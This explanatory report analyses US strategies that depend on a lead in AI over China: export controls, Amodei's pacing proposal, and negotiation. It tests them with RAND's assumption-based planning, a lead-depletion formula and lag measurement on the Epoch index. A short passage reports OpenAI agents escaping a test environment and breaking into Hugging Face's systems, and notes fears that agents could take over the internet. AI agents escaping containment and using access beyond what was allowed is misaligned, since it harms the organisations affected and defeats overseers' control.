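# Testing strategies that assume the United States keeps a lasting lead in AI

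## Strategies that count on an American lead in AI

The world's leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and so far the American ones have usually had the stronger models. Much American planning assumes that this will continue. Officials who restrict chip sales to China, company heads who want to slow down for safety, and people who hope to negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength all make this assumption. In its general form, the lead assumption is that US AI developers will stay ahead of Chinese ones by enough, and for long enough, for a given strategy to work. It is explicit in some plans and implicit in others.

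### The competition and its vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The big American developers mostly keep theirs on their own servers and charge for access. Chinese developers have more often released open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model. That may be changing. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best work private.

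Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. American companies design the best of these chips, and US and allied export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls don't cover rental, so a Chinese company can still train a model on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia, for example.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer may do this with its own models to get a cheaper version, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distill American models without permission. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, US agencies describe the practice as theft on an industrial scale, while China's commerce ministry calls it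 normal technical and commercial practice.

The American lead in AI looked comfortable in May 2024, when the American and Chinese governments first held talks on the technology. It stopped looking comfortable in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Some American businesses began to experiment with Chinese models because they could run and adapt them on their own machines. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Fortune count in which Chinese open models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world for model intelligence shortly afterward, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot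 released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

Observers disagree about this record. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have repeatedly trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, and that American alarm reflects anxiety more than measurement.

### Denial and primacy

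The oldest strategy that depends on a lead is to keep powerful AI out of a rival's hands, or at least to have it first and by a wide margin. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, shaped the American version in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He placed computing, including microelectronics and AI, among three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He also made protecting American technological advantages a pillar of policy, with the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Sweeping export controls followed in October. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, part of the motive was a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, would gain irreversible dominance.

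The Trump administration kept the aim but changed the emphasis. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises the July 2025 plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", as an effort to achieve and keep American supremacy through innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The plan's opening lines, which Asia Times reprints, describe a race for "global dominance" and predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This is a lead in the size and reach of an industry, which a country could hold with a model only slightly better than its rival's or lose despite having a much better one.

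Anthropic sets a more specific goal in its paper of May 2026. It argues that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. Anthropic regards compute as the most important ingredient of AI and the one that China lacks. According to one analysis that the paper cites, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total processing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. In Anthropic's account, Chinese labs have stayed close anyway because they have talented researchers, obtain American chips through smuggling or overseas rental, and distil American models. Anthropic reasons that if their access to both American chips and models were closed off, the difference in compute should start to show in the models they produce.

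The lead should also grow, because more compute lets a lab run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As AI models take over more of the research, the lab with the better models improves them faster. The paper's case for a durable lead depends on this feedback loop, since a static advantage in chips would only keep the gap from shrinking.

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, Washington has tightened the controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, and a leap in capability that an American lab makes that year reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, American models still lead by a few months, but China adopts its slightly weaker models faster across its economy and army, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate systems to much of the world. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important of four fronts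 in the competition. The others are adoption at home, distribution abroad, and a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic asks for stricter enforcement against smuggling, limits on chipmaking equipment and on remote access to chips, penalties for unauthorised distillation, and government support for exports of American AI. It also argues that a wider lead would be safer, because in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed this out to the Global Times when the company's chief executive later repeated the demands.

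### Spending the lead on safety

In September 2026, that chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different use for the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one reliably do what its makers intend and to guard against its misuse, and outsiders would check that they had done so.

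Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents carried out some 17,600 operations, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the whole internet. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, well used, could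 greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. The first gives independent evaluators desks, laptops and access much like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. CzechCrunch describes checkpoints tied to capabilities, so that once a model can escape ordinary containment, for example, its developer must obtain certification before going further. Competitors who made such a deal might break antitrust law, so the government would have to grant an exemption. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

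The second step depends on an American lead. Amodei writes, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if only democracies slow down, their pacing is "limited by the lead" that American companies have over Chinese ones, because any greater slowdown lets the Chinese pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead "as large as possible", and asks for much the same controls on chips, equipment and distillation as his company's May paper. He believes that these controls, if carried out well, would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. This strategy therefore needs denial to succeed first, so that democracies have enough of a lead to slow down without falling behind.

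*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still rejects an outright pause as "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. On China, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei is thus relying on an American lead to support a law that would bind American companies.

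Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours. His statement, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), also promised to admit independent evaluators. President Trump refused. He said the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", and he dismissed the safety warnings as a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Yet Trump and Amodei both want China kept behind; they differ over whether the United States can safely give up any of its lead.

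Chinese state media treated the proposal as an attempt to contain China. An industry commentator in the Global Times called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless". China Daily described the proposal and rival companies' support for it as a coordinated effort to slow China's progress, and argued that a global safety framework without China would not be fully global. The China Daily article, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, still favoured cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

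### Bargaining from strength

A third strategy is to use the lead to get an agreement with China. Anthropic holds that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities, and in its good scenario for 2028, Washington has leverage over Beijing on both AI governance and trade. Similarly, Amodei's third step is to pursue coordination with China while keeping the export controls in place.

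Kumari lists the agreements Amodei has in mind, which range in ambition from bans on certain dangerous uses, through shared tests for acute risks and a global standards body, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the speed limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and puts it at the edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A broad limit on the overall rate of progress would be harder to agree, because each side could gain so much by cheating. Any deal would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that a breach would not give the cheater a decisive military advantage.

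It is uncertain whether a larger lead makes China readier to sign an agreement. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing wants the "containment measures" lifted if Washington wants cooperation. The controls meant to produce leverage would then also obstruct the talks. China has leverage too, because it supplies the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones. Xi Jinping has already used them to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs.

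*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises the more serious possibility that Chinese leaders, faced with an overwhelming American lead, might think they were running out of time to act, and move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Some cooperation has begun without such a lead. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This suggests that modest agreements do not require a commanding advantage, but a hotline requires little of either side, so it is not evidence about harder agreements.

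### Why the same lead can serve one strategy and sink another

An American lead of eight months, to take a hypothetical figure, would be worth having under a strategy of denial. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic argues in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that even six to nine months with superior cyber capabilities "really matters" for national security. In that time, defenders can find and repair weaknesses that Chinese models cannot yet exploit. If the lead turns out to be four months, defenders will have less time, but the policy will still have done some good.

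A mistake about the American lead does far more harm under pacing than under denial. If American companies count on an eight-month lead and slow down by twelve months, Chinese developers who keep their old speed will finish four months ahead, which is the outcome Amodei set out to avoid. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has room to slow down because its real edge is about nine times the compute. Even so, companies that misjudge the lead may not find out until they have already given up the time.

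The strategies also require the lead at different times. If the first country to reach some decisive capability wins for good, the lead matters only at that moment, and a wide margin in 2026 doesn't help if it is gone by 2028. Pacing requires a margin for as long as the slowdown lasts. Negotiation requires a lead that Beijing believes in and that lasts at least until both sides have signed an agreement.

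Washington could also underestimate the lead. Denial would then lose little, but pacing would give up months of safety work that the country had time to do. Qian heard in Washington that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be comfortable with pacing, but nobody there had a clear answer when asked how far ahead was enough.

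## Stating the assumption and the size of lead a strategy needs

Qian asked how far ahead is enough, and concluded from the policies on offer that Washington's working answer was "the larger, the better". Her evidence is a set of conversations on one trip, so somebody may well have a figure that she didn't hear. Anthropic has published a figure of 12 to 24 months, but that is the lead that good policy might secure. Anthropic doesn't work out how much time the United States would need, or for what. Qian worries that without a figure for the lead needed, no lead will ever count as enough, and "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

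The missing figure is the required lead, which is the smallest lead, in months, at which a given strategy still works. It differs between strategies, and for pacing it can be calculated with simple arithmetic. But a required lead is useful only when compared with a falsifiable claim about the actual lead, and most documents don't state one explicitly.

### Finding the assumption in a plan

While helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed a method for finding the assumptions behind a plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method for people who already have a plan and want to know where it could fail. It defines an assumption as any assertion about the future that underlies a plan, including assertions that look like facts. For example, it treats "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as a judgment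 because the number rests on indirect measurement. A claim that the United States leads in AI by seven months is the same sort of judgment.

Assumptions are easiest to spot in sentences of the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that". Such sentences are rare, so the RAND team advises looking for choices. A decision to stress attack over defence reveals more than a promise to produce excellent soldiers, which any army would make. The reader can ask what the planners must believe about the world for that decision to be right. Anthropic makes such a choice when it ranks model intelligence above adoption at home and distribution abroad. The ranking makes sense only if a better model usually brings more power than wider use of a slightly worse one.

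Unstated assumptions are harder to identify. The reader has to show where the plan relies on the assumption, how the plan would suffer if the assumption were false, and that the planners never discuss what they would do in that case. Anthropic, for example, describes a 2028 in which the American lead is down to a few months, but its recommendations are all meant to prevent that outcome rather than prepare for it. Speeches, testimony and interviews with the planners can also help identify unstated assumptions. Dewar and colleagues agreed with the writers of a September 1990 draft Army doctrine on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents had left unstated.

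Most assumptions on such a list don't matter much, so the RAND team keeps only those whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal preparing to, but its doctrine would still have worked if it had fought alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine was in serious trouble if they weren't. The team then asks which of the remaining assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn them within the period the plan covers. Planners have to set this period first, because every assumption is vulnerable over a long enough time. Plausible events that could overturn the assumption of a lasting US lead include looser chip controls, the theft of a model's parameters, or more Chinese training runs in data centres abroad. The team warns planners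 against confusing how quickly things can change with how quickly they probably will.

In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions a plan depends on "load-bearing". In one of his examples, RAND found in 1987 that a proposed military doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Dewar considers that a reasonable belief for the time, though nothing guaranteed it. Once the planners noticed the assumption, they rewrote the doctrine to address the importance of keeping the lead. The assumption held up, and by 2002 Dewar thought it more secure but "somewhat less relevant". A lead can last and still stop mattering, which is roughly what one critic expects of the American lead in AI models.

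US intelligence agencies use a similar exercise, the key assumptions check, to test judgments instead of plans. In the version described in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), analysts first write down their current judgment and every premise, stated or not, that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why each premise must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises the judgment can't hold without, and note what information would undermine them.

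An analyst might judge that American developers are seven months ahead and will still be seven months ahead in 2028. The premises of that judgment include that public models reflect what the laboratories have in private, that the usual tests measure the abilities that matter to the strategy, and that chip controls will stay in force. The last premise need not hold, because any administration can relax the controls.

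Neither method has much experimental support. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies had hardly tried to measure whether such techniques improve analysis. The few studies it found had mixed results. In one, a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments but did little in the other. Research on appointing a devil's advocate found that it sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. Artner, Girven and Bruce also examined a small sample of intelligence papers and found that those using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, which doesn't guarantee that they were more accurate.

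The methods may still help against anchoring, a bias Artner and colleagues describe in which people stay close to the first important piece of information they receive. Qian thinks many people in Washington are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's R1, regardless of what later measurements have found. Someone who learned in 2025 that China was seven months behind could be just as anchored to that number.

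### Rewriting it as a claim that could be false

Bauschard asks which capabilities a "lead in AI" refers to, how large the lead is, and how long it lasts. A testable version of the assumption also has to name the two sides and the policies it takes for granted. Anthropic's claim about a 12-to-24-month lead is a good practice example because it is more specific than most. Anthropic writes that securing such a lead "may be possible" if the United States and its allies act now against chip evasion and distillation.

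A refutable version of the assumption might be: "If Washington has closed off smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and large-scale distillation by the end of 2026, then throughout 2028 the best publicly released Chinese model will score no higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best publicly released American model had scored 12 months earlier." The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into one scale of model capability. The claim expresses the lead as a lag, which is the number of months since the leader's best model had the score that the follower's best model has today.

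Each part of the rewritten claim specifies something the original left open. It counts only public models, although a government worried about secret military uses might care more about private ones. It uses a general index, whereas a strategy for cyber defence would need a test of hacking ability. The measure matters because people easily confuse one kind of lead with another. Qian gives the example of electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and people cite this as a sign that it will win in AI, but without enough advanced chips and memory it can't turn the extra power into useful computation.

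The words "may be possible" also have to be replaced with a probability, such as 60%, because no outcome could refute them.

The list of policies also makes the claim harder to test. If Washington closes two of the three channels and the lead stays at six months, a defender can say that nobody tried the plan. A second claim, for the case in which policy stays as it is, would fix this. Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 more or less supplies one, with controls still weak and Chinese models only a few months behind. A reader in 2028 can then check whichever claim applies. Comparing the two also shows that the company expects most of the lead to come from policy.

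### Seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, did a similar exercise with Anthropic's paper about two weeks after it came out. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded and compares the company's confidence in them to religious faith.

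The first is that transformative AI will arrive within about two years, so whatever decides the competition must happen by then. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. He adds that the date now seems to be 2028, and that people have been telling him since 2017 that such AI was two years away. Ding is right that a deadline that keeps moving should make readers suspicious, but these two dates are weak evidence that this one moved. Anthropic writes that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, and an arrival in 2027 would fit both statements.

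Ding's second and more important criticism is of Anthropic's claim that a government with a new military capability in AI can put it into the field "in weeks, not years". In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he found that more than ten general-purpose technologies, the kind that eventually change most of an economy, spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through dramatic new weapons. He adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of development cycles in the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have overhyped AI's role in drones.

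Ding argues that the case for chip controls also changes if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. The controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and arrange supply chains that future controls can't reach. These drawbacks matter a lot over a decade, though hardly at all to someone who expects the contest to be over by 2028.

The best reply to Ding is that he gives too little weight to AI's ability to speed up its own development. A reader called this an analytical mistake in a comment below the post. Ding had acknowledged that self-improvement might make AI different from earlier technologies, but he answered with a single case, in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main work became designing environments and feedback for the AI agents. Ding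 asks how long a whole economy or army would need to make similar changes.

That question is a fair one about economies and armies, but it has less force against Anthropic's account of how the lead grows, in which better models help a laboratory build still better ones. This requires only a handful of AI companies to reorganise, and they are the most eager adopters, so reorganising is not much of an obstacle. The acceleration that Amodei reported a few months after Ding wrote took place inside such companies. AI capability could therefore advance quickly while its use in the wider world spreads slowly, and Ding's history is evidence only about how its use spreads.

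The third assumption Ding disputes is that China will win on adoption if its models come close to American ones. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". It has strong cloud computing companies, for example, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. He also argues that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian and military industry. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead thinks applications are where China is most likely to dominate, since it already does better at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure. Both may be right, because cloud use is a reasonable guide to how offices will adopt AI, while manufacturing is a better guide to the adoption of robots and drones. Anthropic presents fast Chinese adoption as one scenario, which is a weaker claim than the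 one Ding disputes.

Ding's other four objections vary in strength:

- Anthropic allows for only two futures, one with democratic and one with authoritarian AI. Ding answers that the two countries' systems are already entangled: the American company Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Chinese model. Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical illustrations, but a test of its strategy would need others, such as a large lead in models combined with slow adoption.
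- If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and link software flaws by itself, the Chinese state would have had first access to it. Ding grants this some validity. Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government, though it is unclear whether those rules cover AI laboratories.
- Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation. Here Ding mostly questions Anthropic's standing to complain, given its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. That has no bearing on whether the claim is true.
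- A close race discourages safety. Ding cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding more competing teams raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others. The result concerns the number of teams more than the size of the leader's margin, and Anthropic's fear has some support from events: President Trump gave the need to stay ahead as his reason for refusing to slow down.

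Anyone applying RAND's method would add an eighth item, the belief that the gap between American and Chinese models will grow to a year or more if China loses access to American chips and models. Anthropic's whole plan depends on this belief. Ding says little about it. He mostly disputes how much a lead matters and how soon it brings benefits, so a reader could accept nearly all of his criticism and still expect the United States to be 18 months ahead in 2028.

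### How quickly a slowdown uses up the lead

For pacing, the required lead follows from a short calculation. Count capability in months of normal American progress, so that American laboratories at full speed gain one month of capability per calendar month. Let L0 be their lead at the start. During the slowdown they move at a fraction s of normal speed, and Chinese laboratories move at c, measured against the same American norm. After T months the Americans have gained sT and the Chinese cT, so the lead is

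L = L0 − (c − s)T.

If c is larger than s, the lead runs out after T = L0/(c − s) months. By then the slowdown has put the American laboratories (1 − s)T months behind where they would have been at full speed, and safety researchers can use that delay.

Suppose the lead is seven months, close to the gap that ChinaTalk reports, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. Then s is 0.5 and c is 1. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months, and the slowdown produces seven months of delay. If Chinese laboratories run at only 0.8 of normal American speed, the lead lasts about 23 months and the delay is nearly 12 months.

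| US speed (s) | Chinese speed (c) | Months until a 7-month lead is gone | Delay bought (months) | Lead needed for a 12-month delay | Lead needed for a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 28 | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 10 | 5 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | no limit | any | any |

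The first three rows have the same seven-month delay. If China doesn't slow down (c = 1), each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, whether American companies slow down or stop completely. Slowing down only spreads the delay over a longer period. In general, each month of delay shortens the lead by (c − s)/(1 − s) months, where c is the Chinese pace and s is the American pace during the slowdown. At half speed, this is 0.6 months if the Chinese pace is 0.8, and 1.4 months if it is 1.2.

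Amodei hopes for an "extra year or two" for alignment research, studying what goes on inside models, and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If China keeps up its speed, a delay that long requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, so a seven-month lead is 5 to 17 months too short. If China slows to 80% of its current speed and American companies slow to half of theirs, a seven-month lead allows almost one extra year, but two extra years would require a lead about twice as long.

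These figures let the lead fall to zero, which no American government would plan for. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing" the United States' lead in AI. Taken literally, this requires China to slow down as much as America does. If he means that some lead should remain, the reserve has to go on top:

required lead = reserve + delay × (c − s)/(1 − s).

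A one-year delay needs a lead of 15 months if the reserve is three months and the Chinese pace is 1. With the same reserve, it needs a lead of about 10 months if the Chinese pace is 0.8 and American companies go at half speed.

The answer depends heavily on c, and people disagree about its value. ChinaTalk predicts that c will fall when American companies slow down. A chip shortage could also keep c below 1 whatever the Americans do. The formula assumes both speeds are constant, which is unrealistic when AI is changing the pace of research, so users should update the values every few months. The formula also doesn't account for whether researchers would use the extra time well.

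Slowing down slightly has limited value even when the rival is slow. If a company ran at three-quarters speed against a Chinese pace of 0.8, a seven-month lead would last more than 11 years and give almost three years of delay. But the company would gain only a quarter of a month of delay per month, so the first extra year would take four years to build up, which is too late to help if critical capabilities are a year or two away.

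The same formula applies to the advice to get further ahead first and slow down later. When American laboratories run at full speed, s is 1 and the lead grows by (1 − c) months every month. If the lead was seven months when Anthropic's paper appeared in May 2026, Chinese laboratories would have to run at 0.8 of the American pace throughout for it to reach 12 months by June 2028, and at about a third of that pace for it to reach 24. A 12-month lead, the lower end of Anthropic's range, seems achievable with good policy, but a 24-month lead, the upper end, would need something close to a collapse in Chinese progress, or an American acceleration that Chinese laboratories couldn't match.

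Spending two years at full speed to build up a lead is also risky, because Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety regulation requires far less than pacing. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which broadly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

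Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same work, which is at most about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that paperwork, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce an American compute advantage of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1.

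He also estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If multiplying compute by a given factor always gains the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost is equivalent to a delay of three to six days. The lead needed for ordinary safety rules is therefore less than a week.

The estimate relies on Alexander's guesses about the training costs of models that didn't exist yet. If a training run costs a tenth as much as he guessed, the tests take up ten times the share. He considers the objection that he might be off by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such burdens. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply costs by about 2.6, which on the same scale would use up five to ten months, most or all of a seven-month lead. No bill he discusses comes near that. He notes that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American compute advantage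 to about 2 to 1, which would do far more damage to the lead than any of these rules.

So the race with China is a weak argument against ordinary safety rules, even if the American lead is only a month or two. It is a stronger argument against pacing, which aims to delay new capabilities by months or years.

### Leads for adoption, for a decisive moment and for defence

If the purpose of the lead is a stronger economy or army, it has to last about as long as adoption takes, which Ding's history suggests is years, possibly decades. Suppose a country needs ten years to rebuild its logistics around AI, and its rival gets equally good models seven months later. That delay is about 6% of the ten years. Differences in adoption speed would easily outweigh it. A rival that needs only eight years would finish first despite starting seven months late. A strategy of this kind therefore needs either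 a lead of several years or faster adoption at home, and faster adoption looks easier to achieve.

The required lead is shorter if a single capability decides the contest. Astral Codex Ten describes a case where American models reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while Chinese models are still approaching it. China's advantage in drones and robots would then matter much less. The lead would only have to cover the time between reaching the capability and making the advantage permanent. If AI could design and carry out most of the work of making it permanent, months might be enough. If that work still required new factories, weapons and trained soldiers, Ding's slow timetable would apply again. Nobody has measured this interval, so a strategy that depends on it should state its length as a separate assumption.

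Cyber defence needs the shortest lead of the three, and there is some evidence about its length. Defenders have to find the flaws that a new model can exploit, write repairs, and get users to install them before a rival has an equally good model. One early case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. That month, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025, almost 20 times their monthly average. Ding reads the same episode as a sign that much of their software was already well defended. On either reading, a capable team put a frontier model to work within weeks, far faster than armies adopted electricity.

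Firefox is a favourable example because browsers update themselves. Hospitals and power companies often run old equipment that nobody can patch quickly, and for them even the six to nine months that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra considers valuable might be too short. A reasonable requirement for cyber defence is therefore a lead of a few weeks for well-maintained software and many months for the rest. Defence doesn't use up the lead as pacing does, so a steady three-month lead gives defenders three months' warning with every new model, provided they get access as soon as the model exists.

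## Measuring the gap in months

The pacing calculations started from a seven-month lead. Other published estimates range from about two to 14 months, and some analysts instead report that China is 3% behind. These figures conflict less than they seem to because they are based on different measures.

### Reading the lag off a chart

To measure the lag, an analyst chooses a scale of capability and plots American and Chinese models on a chart, with release dates along the bottom and scores up the side. Each country gets a line showing its best score to date. The line stays flat until a developer releases something better, and then it steps up. The lag is the horizontal distance from the right-hand end of the Chinese line back to the point where the American line passed the same height:

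lag = today − T,

where T is the date on which an American model first beat the score of today's best Chinese model.

The lines have to show the best score to date because new models are often weaker than old ones. In December 2025, DeepSeek released a model that scored slightly below one Alibaba had released in July, but this didn't weaken China's position.

The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points. This gap is easier to read than the lag but harder to use, because strategies take time to carry out and the number of months that one point represents changes from year to year.

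### Putting different tests on one scale

No single test works for a chart that covers several years, because current models get nearly everything right on tests from 2023, and 2023 models would fail almost all of today's tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore compares models only within an era. It takes four tests from the period, scales the scores so that the best result on each test is 100, and averages them. On that measure, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5. This method works for a single comparison, but it doesn't produce a continuous line across the years.

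The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, using a method from the design of school exams. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on how far the model's capability (C) exceeds the test's difficulty (D):

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a = 1. Model X scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, X is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the tests are two units apart. Model Y takes only the easy test and scores 88%, which puts it two units above that test. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts it level with that test and therefore two units above the easy one. Y and Z are therefore equally capable,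 although they never took the same test.

Epoch does this for all its models and tests at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the known test scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful.

The comparison depends on models like X that have taken both an old test and a new one. If there are few of them, the distance between the tests is uncertain, and so is every comparison that relies on it. The index also reduces each model to one number, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

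The choice of scale can greatly change the measured gap. On the ECI scores that Epoch published in October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was about three and a half months behind at release. SemiAnalysis matched it with GPT-4o, which implies a gap of seven and a half months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) gets 9.8 months from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. Yaroslavvb warns that this index uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, so the oldest models all score low and their order is unreliable. That is a good reason to trust the index's figure for DeepSeek-V3 less than the other two.

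### A worked case from December 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 152.03 (uncertainty range 148.77 to 157.16) and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.60 (140.97 to 147.18). The American model is 7.4 points ahead and the ranges don't overlap, so there is little doubt that it is better.

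To turn this into months, the analyst needs the history of the American line:

| American model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.03 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.42 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.99 |

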